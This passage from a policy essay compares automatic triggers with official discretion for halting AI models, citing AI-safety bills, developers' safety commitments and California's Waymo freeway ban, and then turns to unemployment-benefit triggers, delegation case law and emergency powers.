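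There is a case for separating incident reports from the decision to halt a model. If every report led to a halt, developers would lose revenue whenever they reported an incident, so they would have a strong reason to decide that borderline incidents didn't need reporting.

The European Commission's powers go further than any of the three states' reporting rules. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the terms used for other crises, this is a standing authority, and no number of incidents obliges the Commission to use it. The Commission may first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the developer. A panel of independent scientists can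 alert it to a dangerous model, but the alert doesn't restrict the model.

### Promises that depend on a test

Developers have also set triggers for themselves. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model shows a specified capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer will have specified safeguards in place before going further. The trigger is a test result, so the commitment is supposed to take effect before the model harms anyone. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those limits.

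Several of the leading developers have since loosened their promises, and each change has had something to do with competitors:

- OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
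- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, warned that one company's security measures would be worth much less if the rest of the industry did not adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it gave up the promise to do so alone, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that stopping while less careful companies carried on could leave the world less safe.

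Anthropic's reasons included both competition and its finding that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. This uncertainty is a problem for any trigger based on capabilities, including one in a law.

Companies have kept their less expensive promises more reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. These safeguards cost some money and made the models refuse some harmless questions, but the companies could still sell their products. A pause would have cost them much more. The evidence covers only a few companies over about three years, but it suggests that under competition a developer will keep a voluntary promise to add safeguards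 more readily than one to stop.

SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can openly weaken its promises without penalty. Many governments are choosing this kind of rule, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish such frameworks.

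### What Congress might let officials stop

Three American proposals described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would let the government block dangerous AI models, a power that the state reporting rules do not give officials. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and establish evaluations of advanced models, but none is law.

| Proposal | How it would check models | What officials could do | Main choice left to officials |
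|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations verify them | Block a dangerous model | What counts as safe enough, since there are no binding federal standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Independent organizations verify them | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release | Whether to approve each model |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies test them before internal or external use | Block a release, order an emergency halt, or limit how fast capabilities grow | What the standards require and when a danger justifies a halt |

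The MONITOR Act would contain the most automatic rule of the three, even though an official would decide every case, because a model would stay unreleased unless the regulator approved it. A regulator with only a power to block has to act to stop a release. Requiring approval protects the public when officials are slow, but it also delays safe models. The requirement applies before release, so it would do less about a model that starts to fail after a million people have begun using it.

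Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing approach. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes that approach as a de facto licensing system based on a framework the administration had not published by mid-October, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A published law could leave officials just as much choice, but developers and courts would at least know what officials were supposed to consider.

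The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with emergencies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes its "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without most of the evaluations and standards that might show whether a halt was justified.

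The Hugging Face incident had already prompted a narrower proposal, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu and other members of both parties introduced in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The test would be whether the system could cause "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the same incident by trying to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

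Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill in Congress that sets numerical thresholds for blocking a model. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

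These numbers would limit when officials could halt a model. Crossing them would permit a halt but not require one, and someone would still have to predict the number of victims. If an official expected a failing model to injure 40 people, the draft would not allow a halt, however certain the official was. If the official thought there was a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths, whether the draft allowed a halt would depend on what "foreseeable" and "imminent" mean.

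Critics objected that the draft would protect developers more than the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. A strict test does have the advantage of making it harder for a government to use a flimsy pretext to shut down a company it dislikes. But Anthropic sells the models that the test would protect, and after the backlash it said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

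### California's freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted an AI system, Waymo's driverless taxis, without a numerical trigger. Waymo needs DMV permits to operate in the state. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread on social media.

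On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars kept entering construction zones even though Waymo had already taken corrective action and was under restrictions. Nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 closure, and no car had hit anything.

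An automatic rule triggered by an injury would have left the cars on the freeways until someone was hurt. A rule triggered by any entry into a closed construction zone would have taken them off by 5 November, six days before the DMV acted, but it would have treated one car clipping the edge of a closure the same as three cars driving into it. The DMV could consider that the problem kept coming back after attempts to fix it, and could fit the restriction to the danger. Its order covered both commercial rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but left the cars free to use city streets.

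Discretion also had drawbacks. The DMV announced the order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect, so most people learned of an "imminent hazard" 12 days after the incident on Highway 101. The order also applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. Waymo paused those rides itself, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the pause to days after the DMV's finding. If the cause was a fault in software that all the cars shared, passengers in those three cities were exposed to it for longer than passengers in California.

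It is hard to say whether the ban made people safer. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If passengers switched to cars with human drivers, the ban could have led to more crashes. But the DMV was concerned about the danger to road crews working behind cones, which an average over all kinds of driving doesn't measure.

The DMV also had an easier job than a regulator of general-purpose models would have. It knew where the cars operated and what they were for, and passengers could get home another way. A language model may be answering students' questions, handling insurance claims and helping doctors at the same time, and a regulator might not know about many of its uses.

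### The cost of stopping and the cost of waiting

A halt costs users something even if the alarm is right, so it is worth starting only if the harm it is likely to prevent is larger. Suppose a real failure does $50 million of harm an hour, and officials need six hours to find out whether an alarm is real. Waiting would cost $300 million if it is. A halt that costs users $20 million an hour would cost $120 million in either case, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real failure is above 40%. The same calculation gives much lower thresholds for less disruptive responses:

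| Response during the six hours | Cost to users per hour | Chance of a real failure that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, and users have no backup | $20 million | Over 40% |
| Full halt, and users have a backup | $5 million | Over 10% |
| Restriction on the riskiest use only | $1 million | Over 2% |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 4%, still a tenth of the threshold for a full halt without a backup. A milder response can be justified on much less evidence, as with trading halts.

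The table also shows why preparation by users matters. A hospital loses less in a halt if it can switch to another model or if its staff still practise working without one. If no hospital has prepared in either way, officials will hesitate to stop a failing model even when they have good evidence of the failure. When a society depends more on a single system, the case for stopping it after a failure is stronger, but stopping it is also harder.

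Some harm from a wrongful halt is hard to measure in money. Patients might wait longer for a diagnosis, and a company might miss a cyberattack because it relied on the model to watch its network. Halting a model because attackers misuse it would also take it away from defenders, such as the researchers who used a model to investigate the PHP flaws.

If false alarms from a sensitive trigger halted a widely used model 20 times a year for six hours each time, its users would lose 120 hours of service. They might move to a provider with a less sensitive trigger, perhaps in another country, and the rule would then cover fewer of the systems people used.

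Late action can be much worse if the harm spreads. If a failure did $1 million of damage in its first hour and the hourly damage then doubled every hour, the total would be $63 million after six hours and would pass $1 billion in the tenth. A developer in California could report such an incident within the 24-hour limit and still be far too late to help contain it. A regulator that took six days to act, as the DMV did, could only deal with the aftermath.

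When a model fails that fast, probably only the developer can stop it in time. But the developer would lose revenue immediately by stopping it, while much of the harm from leaving it running might fall on other people. An official has a different bias, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they could have stopped than for thousands of small losses caused by an unnecessary halt. Neither is a neutral judge of when to act, which is the best argument for setting at least some of the conditions for a halt beforehand.

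Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes proposals in California and Congress for assuming that someone will recognize an imminent catastrophe. It asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposed "model containment playbooks", coordinated plans to limit the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems. A playbook could name emergency contacts at the developer, the regulator and the largest hospitals, and set the order in which services shut down. OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the idea specifies no trigger, so it leaves open when anyone would have to use the plan.

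Even a well-prepared halt stops only the copies of a model that the developer controls. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run it. A regulator could order the company to stop distributing the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The decision to release such a model is therefore close to the last chance to stop it.

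## Does automatic law weaken democratic control?

Automatic law takes a decision away from the legislators in office when a shock arrives, which is a real loss of democratic control. But those legislators may not get to decide anyway, because in a fast crisis the President often acts alone, under emergency powers that Congress finds very hard to take back. Under an automatic law, the government at least carries out terms that a legislature voted on.

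### The case against triggers

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970. Voters had elected that Congress in 1968, when the voting age was 21 in most states, so hardly any American now under 79 had a say in it. Later Congresses amended the programme, but the terms agreed in 1970 still affect who gets help in a recession.

An automatic law can start spending money or restricting a company without a vote by anyone now in office. It can also take help away, as it did in Minnesota in late 2020, when no legislator had to vote to end the payments. Angry voters had nobody obvious to punish, because most of the people who wrote the formula had left office long before and their successors had not made the decision to stop the payments.

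An automatic law also gives power to whoever defines the statistic that triggers it. The insured unemployment rate leaves out people who are already on an extension, and that definition did as much to end Minnesota's payments as the 5% threshold. A politician who wouldn't dare vote to cut benefits might accept a technical change to the definition that has the same effect.

The objection is most serious when an automatic measure takes something away. A company that must stop selling its product will want to appeal to someone who can change the outcome, and a formula alone doesn't provide a way to do that.

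### Why legislators give up a vote

Legislators sometimes agree to automatic rules even though voting for popular benefits wins elections. Weaver's *Automatic Government* (1988) examines why, using the example of *indexing*, the automatic adjustment of benefits or taxes for inflation. By the late 1980s, more than a third of the US federal budget went to indexed programmes. Without indexing, members of Congress could have raised Social Security, the public pension, in every election year and taken the credit.

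Weaver compared debates over Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets. He concluded that legislators often gave up chances to claim credit because they cared more about avoiding blame. Congressional pay is the easiest case to understand, since legislators don't want to defend a vote to raise their own salaries.

This finding partly supports the democratic objection, because some legislators may choose automatic rules so that voters can't hold them responsible. It also suggests which AI triggers Congress would find attractive. Extending benefits in a slump is popular, so legislators have a reason to vote on each extension themselves rather than make it automatic. Congress would make powerful enemies each time it raised a tax on AI companies, so sponsors might prefer to vote once for a tax that rises automatically with unemployment,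 as in Representative Casar's bill.

Weaver's cases are weaker evidence about emergencies. Inflation adjustments are small and regular, whereas a wave of AI layoffs might happen once. He also found that the effects of indexing varied substantially between programmes.

### Which minority gets its way?

Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, argues that leaving a law alone can change policy as much as amending it. In what he calls *policy drift*, conditions change, Congress doesn't respond, and the law stops doing what most people want from it. In 1983, for example, Congress passed a Social Security deal meant to keep the system solvent for at least 75 years, but the forecasts behind it proved too optimistic. By 2016 the system had less than 20 years of solvency left, and Congress had still not acted.

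Kamin would write more adjustments into laws from the start. He rejects the complaint that this binds future majorities unfairly, because Congress also entrenches a choice when it gives the decision to an agency or when it writes no adjustment and lets the policy drift as conditions change.

The Senate's rules show why he has a point. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Suppose that the House and the President would accept whatever the Senate passed during a slump:

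| Senators who want emergency aid | Without a trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Aid passes | Aid starts |
| 51–59 | No aid, although most senators want it | Aid starts |
| 41–49 | No aid | Aid starts, although most senators oppose it |
| 40 or fewer | No aid | The Senate can repeal the trigger |

A minority of senators can get its way whether aid is automatic or discretionary. The automatic trigger is less democratic only when most senators have turned against the aid but lack the 60 votes to repeal it. The range of votes where this happens could be narrower in practice, because a special procedure for budget bills avoids the filibuster, or wider, because a President can veto a repeal.

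Kamin accepts that a minority could protect an adjustment that most people had come to dislike. But he thinks the adjustment is more likely to suit the majority, since a broad coalition will usually have designed it to do so. That argument is persuasive for unemployment benefits, which Congress has extended in one recession after another, but less so for rules about AI, because the technology may change so much in a few years that the original coalition would no longer support the law.

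He was more worried in his earlier work. Brookings' *In Good Times and Bad* (2016), a summary of a previous paper by Kamin, warned that indexing "can entrench old policies". For example, an automatic adjustment might improve an outdated law just enough for legislators to leave it alone.

Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, tested that possibility with a worked example. The top tax rate is 25%. Inequality has grown, so the typical member of each house now wants 35% and the President wants 40%. Under an ordinary law, all three would gain from a rise to 35%, so Congress has a good reason to act. Now suppose the law ties the rate to a measure of inequality:

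- If the index lifts the rate to 36%, Congress would like it lower and the President would like it higher, so they can't agree on a change. The rate is already between what they want.
- If it lifts the rate to 34%, everyone would still prefer 35%, but one point may not be worth a fight. The automatic rule has then kept the rate slightly too low.

Kysar considers the second case too narrow to matter much. Without the index, a deadlocked Congress might have left the rate at 25%, much further from what anyone wanted.

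She concedes in a footnote that part of this advantage comes from her definition, because she assumes that the index follows what legislators want. AI could break that assumption. If displaced workers gave up looking for jobs, an unemployment trigger could stay off just as voters wanted more help. Legislators who preferred to do nothing could then point to the trigger as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Past recessions are somewhat reassuring, because Congress passed emergency programmes in 2008 and 2020 even though Extended Benefits already existed.

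### Debating before the crisis

Supporters of triggers reply that legislators still debate the policy, but earlier and under better conditions. A legislature that starts years ahead has time to ask economists to simulate different designs and to let agencies build the systems, which Congress could not do in March 2020.

Kysar adds that Congress would have little time for anything new if it had to reconsider every existing law whenever conditions changed. She also expects automatic laws to contain fewer favours for special interests, because legislators can't be sure who will benefit from a formula years later.

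Legislating in calm periods has its own dangers, though, because few voters follow a bill about a crisis that hasn't happened, while the companies it would regulate do. For example, Anthropic's draft thresholds for blocking an AI model became public only because Politico obtained them.

Legislators can also use a formula to favour a particular company. Kysar describes a tax exemption for children's wooden arrows, written so narrowly that it fits one company, Rose City Archery. Congress could also link the exemption to the company's market share, so that the tax break grew when its share fell. She treats this as a minor risk, because the company might later stop qualifying or its rivals might start to qualify. The risk is probably greater with frontier AI, where a rule based on computing power or revenue may apply to only a handful of developers.

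Legislators can also use a law that never adjusts to avoid accountability. Kysar imagines a tax of 10% on the first $10,000 of income and 25% on the rest. Someone who earns $20,000 pays $3,500, or 17.5%. If prices and pay both double, the same person earns $40,000, which buys no more than $20,000 did before, but their tax rises to $8,500, or just over 21%, without a vote.

Congress used to let inflation push taxpayers into higher brackets and then pass tax cuts, which gave members a chance to reward their supporters. In 1981 it agreed to index the brackets to inflation. Unemployment insurance has a similar problem, because when benefits run out in a slump and Congress does nothing, there may be no vote to show who was responsible.

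Automatic rules can even hold legislators to their promises. In 2017 some senators wanted the tax cuts they were debating to shrink if the economy grew too slowly. That would have tested the claim that the cuts would produce growth, but the Senate's adviser on procedure said the idea would not work under the chamber's rules.

### Who controls the number?

Shaviro (2017), in *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, notes that indexing may keep a policy the same "by some metric". The choice of metric can matter more than any later vote. If prices rise by 2% a year and wages by 3%, a monthly benefit of $1,000 would grow over 30 years to about $1,810 when linked to prices and about $2,430 when linked to wages. Supporters of either version could say they had protected the benefit.

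Congress made a choice of this kind in 2017, when it switched the income tax to a measure of inflation that usually rises more slowly than the old one. Taxpayers therefore move into higher brackets a little sooner. Few people noticed, but Congress voted on it. The democratic problem is more serious when the definition changes without a vote, or when officials choose it themselves.

A law can prevent most of this if Congress picks the statistic, the threshold and the response, and leaves the agency only the calculation. Kamin describes the agency's role under such a law as "ministerial". But if the law freezes the statistic's definition, the old series may become less accurate as statisticians improve their methods. The agency could publish the old and new versions together for a while, so that legislators can see how the new one would affect the trigger before they adopt it.

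Kysar points out that the power to define an index often reduces the President's power. Congress has told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate air pollutants that may endanger public health, and the agency's approach to greenhouse gases has depended heavily on politics. She suggests an index of measurements such as temperature and sea level that would automatically tighten or loosen some requirements. Under such an index, a new President could not change the policy simply by appointing someone else to run the agency.

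But she recommends this only where Congress can foresee roughly what will happen and measure it. Unemployment meets that test much better than a kind of AI failure that nobody has seen.

### Laws that wait for a fact

The US Supreme Court has for more than two centuries allowed *contingent legislation*, which takes effect only when an official announces something. Such a law might look like an illegal transfer of power, because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress.

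In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that revived trade restrictions on Britain. The restrictions returned after the President proclaimed that France had stopped violating American trading rights and Britain did not then do the same. But France was still seizing American ships, so even a condition that looked purely factual gave the President real power over whether the law applied.

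Later cases allowed more judgment. *Field v. Clark* (1892) upheld a law that told the President to end duty-free imports of goods such as sugar and coffee from countries whose own tariffs he found unreasonable. In *J.W. Hampton* (1928), the Court let the President adjust tariff rates to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

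An unemployment trigger requires less judgment from officials than any of these laws did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes the unemployment rate for other purposes, and the law specifies the response. A power to halt an AI model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" is closer to *Hampton*, because someone has to judge the danger. Bayraktar's surcharge on AI profits could resemble either one, depending on whether Congress or the Treasury chose the weights in the formula.

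For a time the Court seemed likely to become stricter about delegation. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold a delegation of power but said he was willing to reconsider the limits in a suitable case (Adler and Walker 2020). The Court returned to the question in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which discusses *Hampton* (TaxProf Blog 2026). Over a dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch, it upheld a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for service in poor and rural areas, and it did not require Congress to set a maximum amount. A law could therefore probably let an agency calculate what AI companies owe, as long as Congress clearly stated what the money was for and how to calculate the amount.

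### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts can't keep up with a crisis, so the executive takes charge and is restrained more by public opinion than by the law. If they are right, a country that refuses to legislate in advance will usually get a presidential order instead of a democratic debate.

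The pandemic only partly fits their account. Congress acted fast enough in March 2020, when both parties agreed, but when they deadlocked that summer, President Trump used the disaster law to create his own benefit.

Trump's tariffs are a better test. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict trade and freeze property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and became the first President to use the Act to impose tariffs. Within about ten weeks he had raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%.

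The U.S. Supreme Court ended this on 20 February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Posner and Vermeule therefore underrate the law as a restraint, at least on a measure that lasts long enough for a court to rule on it. But the decision came more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs. Lower courts had put their own rulings on hold in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

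Congress could have ended the emergencies sooner, but only by passing a law. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses cancel an emergency by a resolution that the President could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives alone had voted to overturn immigration officials' decision to let a man stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel executive action in this way, because a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the President.

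Congress rewrote the emergencies law to match, so a President can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019, Trump vetoed two resolutions to end the emergency he had declared to build a border wall, and Congress failed to override him both times.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but this leaves the review to the person who holds the power. Chief Justice John Roberts observed in *Learning Resources* that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act alone remain in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, which began in 1979 and ended when the hostages were released in January 1981.

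The number shows that discretionary powers bind the future too. Jimmy Carter, elected in 1976, declared an emergency that is still in force 50 years after that election. The number doesn't prove abuse, since many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress has shown little desire to end.

Repealing a trigger is about as hard as ending an emergency, because each takes a new law, so the important difference is how much the government can do until then. If Casar's bill became law, unemployment would determine the tax rate, and companies could work out in advance what they would owe. An emergency lets a President change policy from one day to the next, as Trump did when he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 84% to 125% a day after setting it. Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

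### What the tariff ruling means for an AI emergency

Six justices agreed in *Learning Resources* that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, but they disagreed about why. Roberts and two others relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. They added that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Because only three justices supported the part about major questions, it does not bind other courts, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

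A President facing mass layoffs could not use the 1977 Act to tax AI companies and pay the laid-off workers. The Act is also poorly suited to controlling a dangerous model that an American company built and runs in the United States, because it covers threats that come largely from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest.

Congress can give the executive such powers if it does so explicitly. Roberts listed several tariff laws that name the power and limit it. One allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. Casar's bill would state the tax and the condition that raises it, so the tax would have the explicit authority that Trump's tariffs lacked.

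Officials who improvise with an older law run a greater risk. During the pandemic, the government tried to use a workplace safety law to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans, and the Supreme Court refused to read the law that broadly. A regulator who stopped a widely used AI model under a vague safety law could face the same challenge, and a court might allow the model back into service before anyone had fixed it.

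## Can automatic rules and political judgment be combined?

Governments can combine automatic rules with political judgment, and some already do. Germany has a permanent programme that supports workers whose employers cut their hours, and in a crisis the government makes it more generous. The main difficulty with any combination is deciding what happens to a measure if the people who are supposed to confirm, renew or cancel it do nothing.

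### Five mixed designs

| Design | Problem it addresses | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start with an early sunset, a date on which the measure ends unless legislators renew it | Legislators start late, and the rule may not fit the shock for long | The measure ends |
| Default that runs until the legislature votes it off | Help stops when legislators deadlock | The measure continues |
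| Trigger that an official must confirm | False alarms | Depends on the law |
| Tiers that need more approval as measures get harsher or last longer | Emergency powers become permanent | The harshest measures end first |
| Bills drafted and delivery systems tested in advance, but not enacted | Drafting and delivery take too long | Nothing starts |

The first two designs can start the same way but differ in what happens if Congress can't agree. Suppose a trigger adds 13 weeks to unemployment benefits in January, and by June Congress is deadlocked over what to do next. With a six-month sunset, the extra weeks end. With a default, they continue until Congress passes a law to stop them, which the President could veto. Opponents of a measure are therefore in a stronger position under a sunset, and supporters under a default.

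Switzerland combines a condition, a confirmation and a sunset in one rule. Its version of the German short-time work programme normally pays benefits for up to 12 months. After one extension to 18 months, the government may grant a further extension only if official forecasts show no recovery in the labour market over the next 12 months. It granted one in May 2025, for the year from 1 August, according to *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025). Because the federal government produces the forecasts itself, the condition limits ministers only if the forecasters are independent of them.

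Legislators who draft a bill in advance without passing it keep full discretion over what to do when a shock comes. They can also work out beforehand the kind of detail that Congress had to settle within weeks in March 2020, when old state computers ruled out anything more precise than a flat payment. A draft alone would not have fixed those computers. States could test theirs every year by processing thousands of invented claims and paying a small real supplement to a few hundred people. In Austria, Angel and Böhs's *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work* focused on developing a "blueprint" for using the country's programme on a mass scale again. But legislators could still deadlock over whether to pass a bill they had prepared.

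### Corrections on top of a rule

In *Fiscal resiliency in a deeply uncertain world*, Peter Orszag, Robert Rubin and Joseph Stiglitz propose combining automatic rules and political judgment in what they call "semiautonomous discretion". The budget would adjust automatically to things that predictably affect it, and policymakers would remain free to correct the result. They distrust simple targets, such as a fixed ratio of debt to GDP, because nobody can reliably forecast interest rates or the next shock.

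The Fiscal Times' *Orszag, Rubin and Stiglitz Call for a New Fiscal Framework* lists their five recommendations:

- Rely more on automatic stabilizers such as unemployment benefits.
- Create a permanent infrastructure programme that spends more in downturns, or when projects promise high returns.
- Borrow for longer periods, so that a rise in interest rates affects the budget more slowly.
- Link Social Security to life expectancy.
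- Leave policymakers fewer routine decisions, so that they can concentrate on adjustments as circumstances change.

Under the second recommendation, for example, a programme might spend $50 billion a year and add $10 billion for each percentage point of unemployment above 5%. At 8% it would spend $80 billion without a vote. Congress would then start its debate from $80 billion instead of zero, and could add $20 billion for a region hit by a factory closure or cut the total if builders were already fully employed.

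The three call their plan "more a sketch than a full fiscal plan", and it doesn't stop legislators from overriding their own rules. If Congress can correct a formula, it can also cancel it, as it cancelled Medicare's limits on doctors' fees.

Even a rule that legislators can override saves them time. Equitable Growth's *Tax and Macroeconomics* (2020) argues that automatic benefits and aid to states would let Congress focus on what is new about a recession, such as a virus or a banking failure, instead of repeating old arguments. Dynan and Elmendorf likewise say their proposed stabilizer could not replace measures designed for a particular crisis, such as mortgage relief.

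### A bridge or a substitute?

How soon the automatic part should end depends on whether legislators will take over. In *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, Blanchard and Summers (2020) raise this question about "semiautomatic" stabilizers, by which they mean any tax or spending measure that starts when a statistic crosses a threshold. That includes Extended Benefits, which no official has to confirm. Such a measure can provide support until legislators act, or take the place of legislation if they never do.

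Blanchard and Summers tested the difference with a simple model of a temporary tax credit for business investment. Without the credit, a slump reduces output by 1.2%. If companies expect the government to act after a year, a five-year credit limits the fall to 0.6%, and a one-year credit limits it to just over 0.4%. The shorter credit works better because companies hurry to invest before it ends. If nobody expects the government to act, a short credit loses this advantage, since a longer one also supports later demand. In that case, they prefer a credit with no fixed end, because nobody knows how long the slump will last.

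In each of the three American recessions examined, Congress and the President eventually added their own measures. But the response after 1990 was small and late, and the one after 2001 was large partly because the Bush administration wanted lasting tax cuts anyway. This mixed record gives only limited support for letting automatic measures expire early and relying on politicians to act.

A short credit gives companies a reason to buy machines sooner, an advantage that also doesn't carry over to unemployment benefits. Laid-off workers can't move up expenses like rent, so an early expiry date makes the payments they live on less certain without offering that advantage.

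Blanchard and Summers favour unemployment over output as the trigger. In American data from 1950 to 2019, temporary shocks accounted for 53–81% of the variance of unemployment two years ahead, but only 11–25% of the variance of output, so a rise in unemployment has usually signalled a temporary slump. AI could change that pattern if displaced workers could not find new jobs. Temporary support would then not be enough, and legislators would need to design something permanent.

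### Making emergency powers harder to renew

For restrictions on people or companies, the greater danger is that the measure never ends. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for emergency powers after terrorist attacks, such as detaining suspects without the usual evidence. Each renewal needs more votes than the last:

| Period | Approval needed | Senators who could end it, out of 100 |
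|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

An emergency that kept the support of 75 senators would last about seven months and end at the first vote that required 80. Ackerman expects the executive to use its powers more carefully when it knows it will soon need the opposition's votes. Legislators who backed the emergency at first can also change sides more safely by saying they gave it a fair chance. He cites Israel as a warning about simple majorities. Its parliament could renew a state of emergency indefinitely by simple majority, and the country had been under one since its creation.

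The escalator would work poorly for unemployment benefits, because two years into a slump 21 senators could stop payments that the other 79 wanted. It better suits a power to shut down AI models, but if a model were still dangerous after seven months, a small minority could let it back on the market. Legislators would need to use those months to pass an ordinary law to deal with any lasting danger.

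Ackerman considered a constitutional amendment unrealistic in the United States and suggested an ordinary law setting out the procedure. Such a law would be weaker, since a later Congress could repeal it without an 80% vote.

### Short-time work in Germany

Germany's short-time work programme, *Kurzarbeit*, combines a standing measure with a government decision. An employer cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay that workers lose, or 67% for parents. Suppose a worker without children takes home €2,500 a month and their hours fall by 30%. They lose €750 and get €450 back, leaving them with €2,200.

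*Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards on short-time work payments. Normally at least a third of a firm's employees must lose at least 10% of their hours, and the firm must first use up its workers' saved overtime. Payments remain provisional until a final check. The law limits how long they can last, but the government can extend the limit by ordinance when labour market conditions are exceptional. It raised the limit to 18 months in November 2008 and 24 in May 2009, then lowered it in steps to 12 by the end of 2010.

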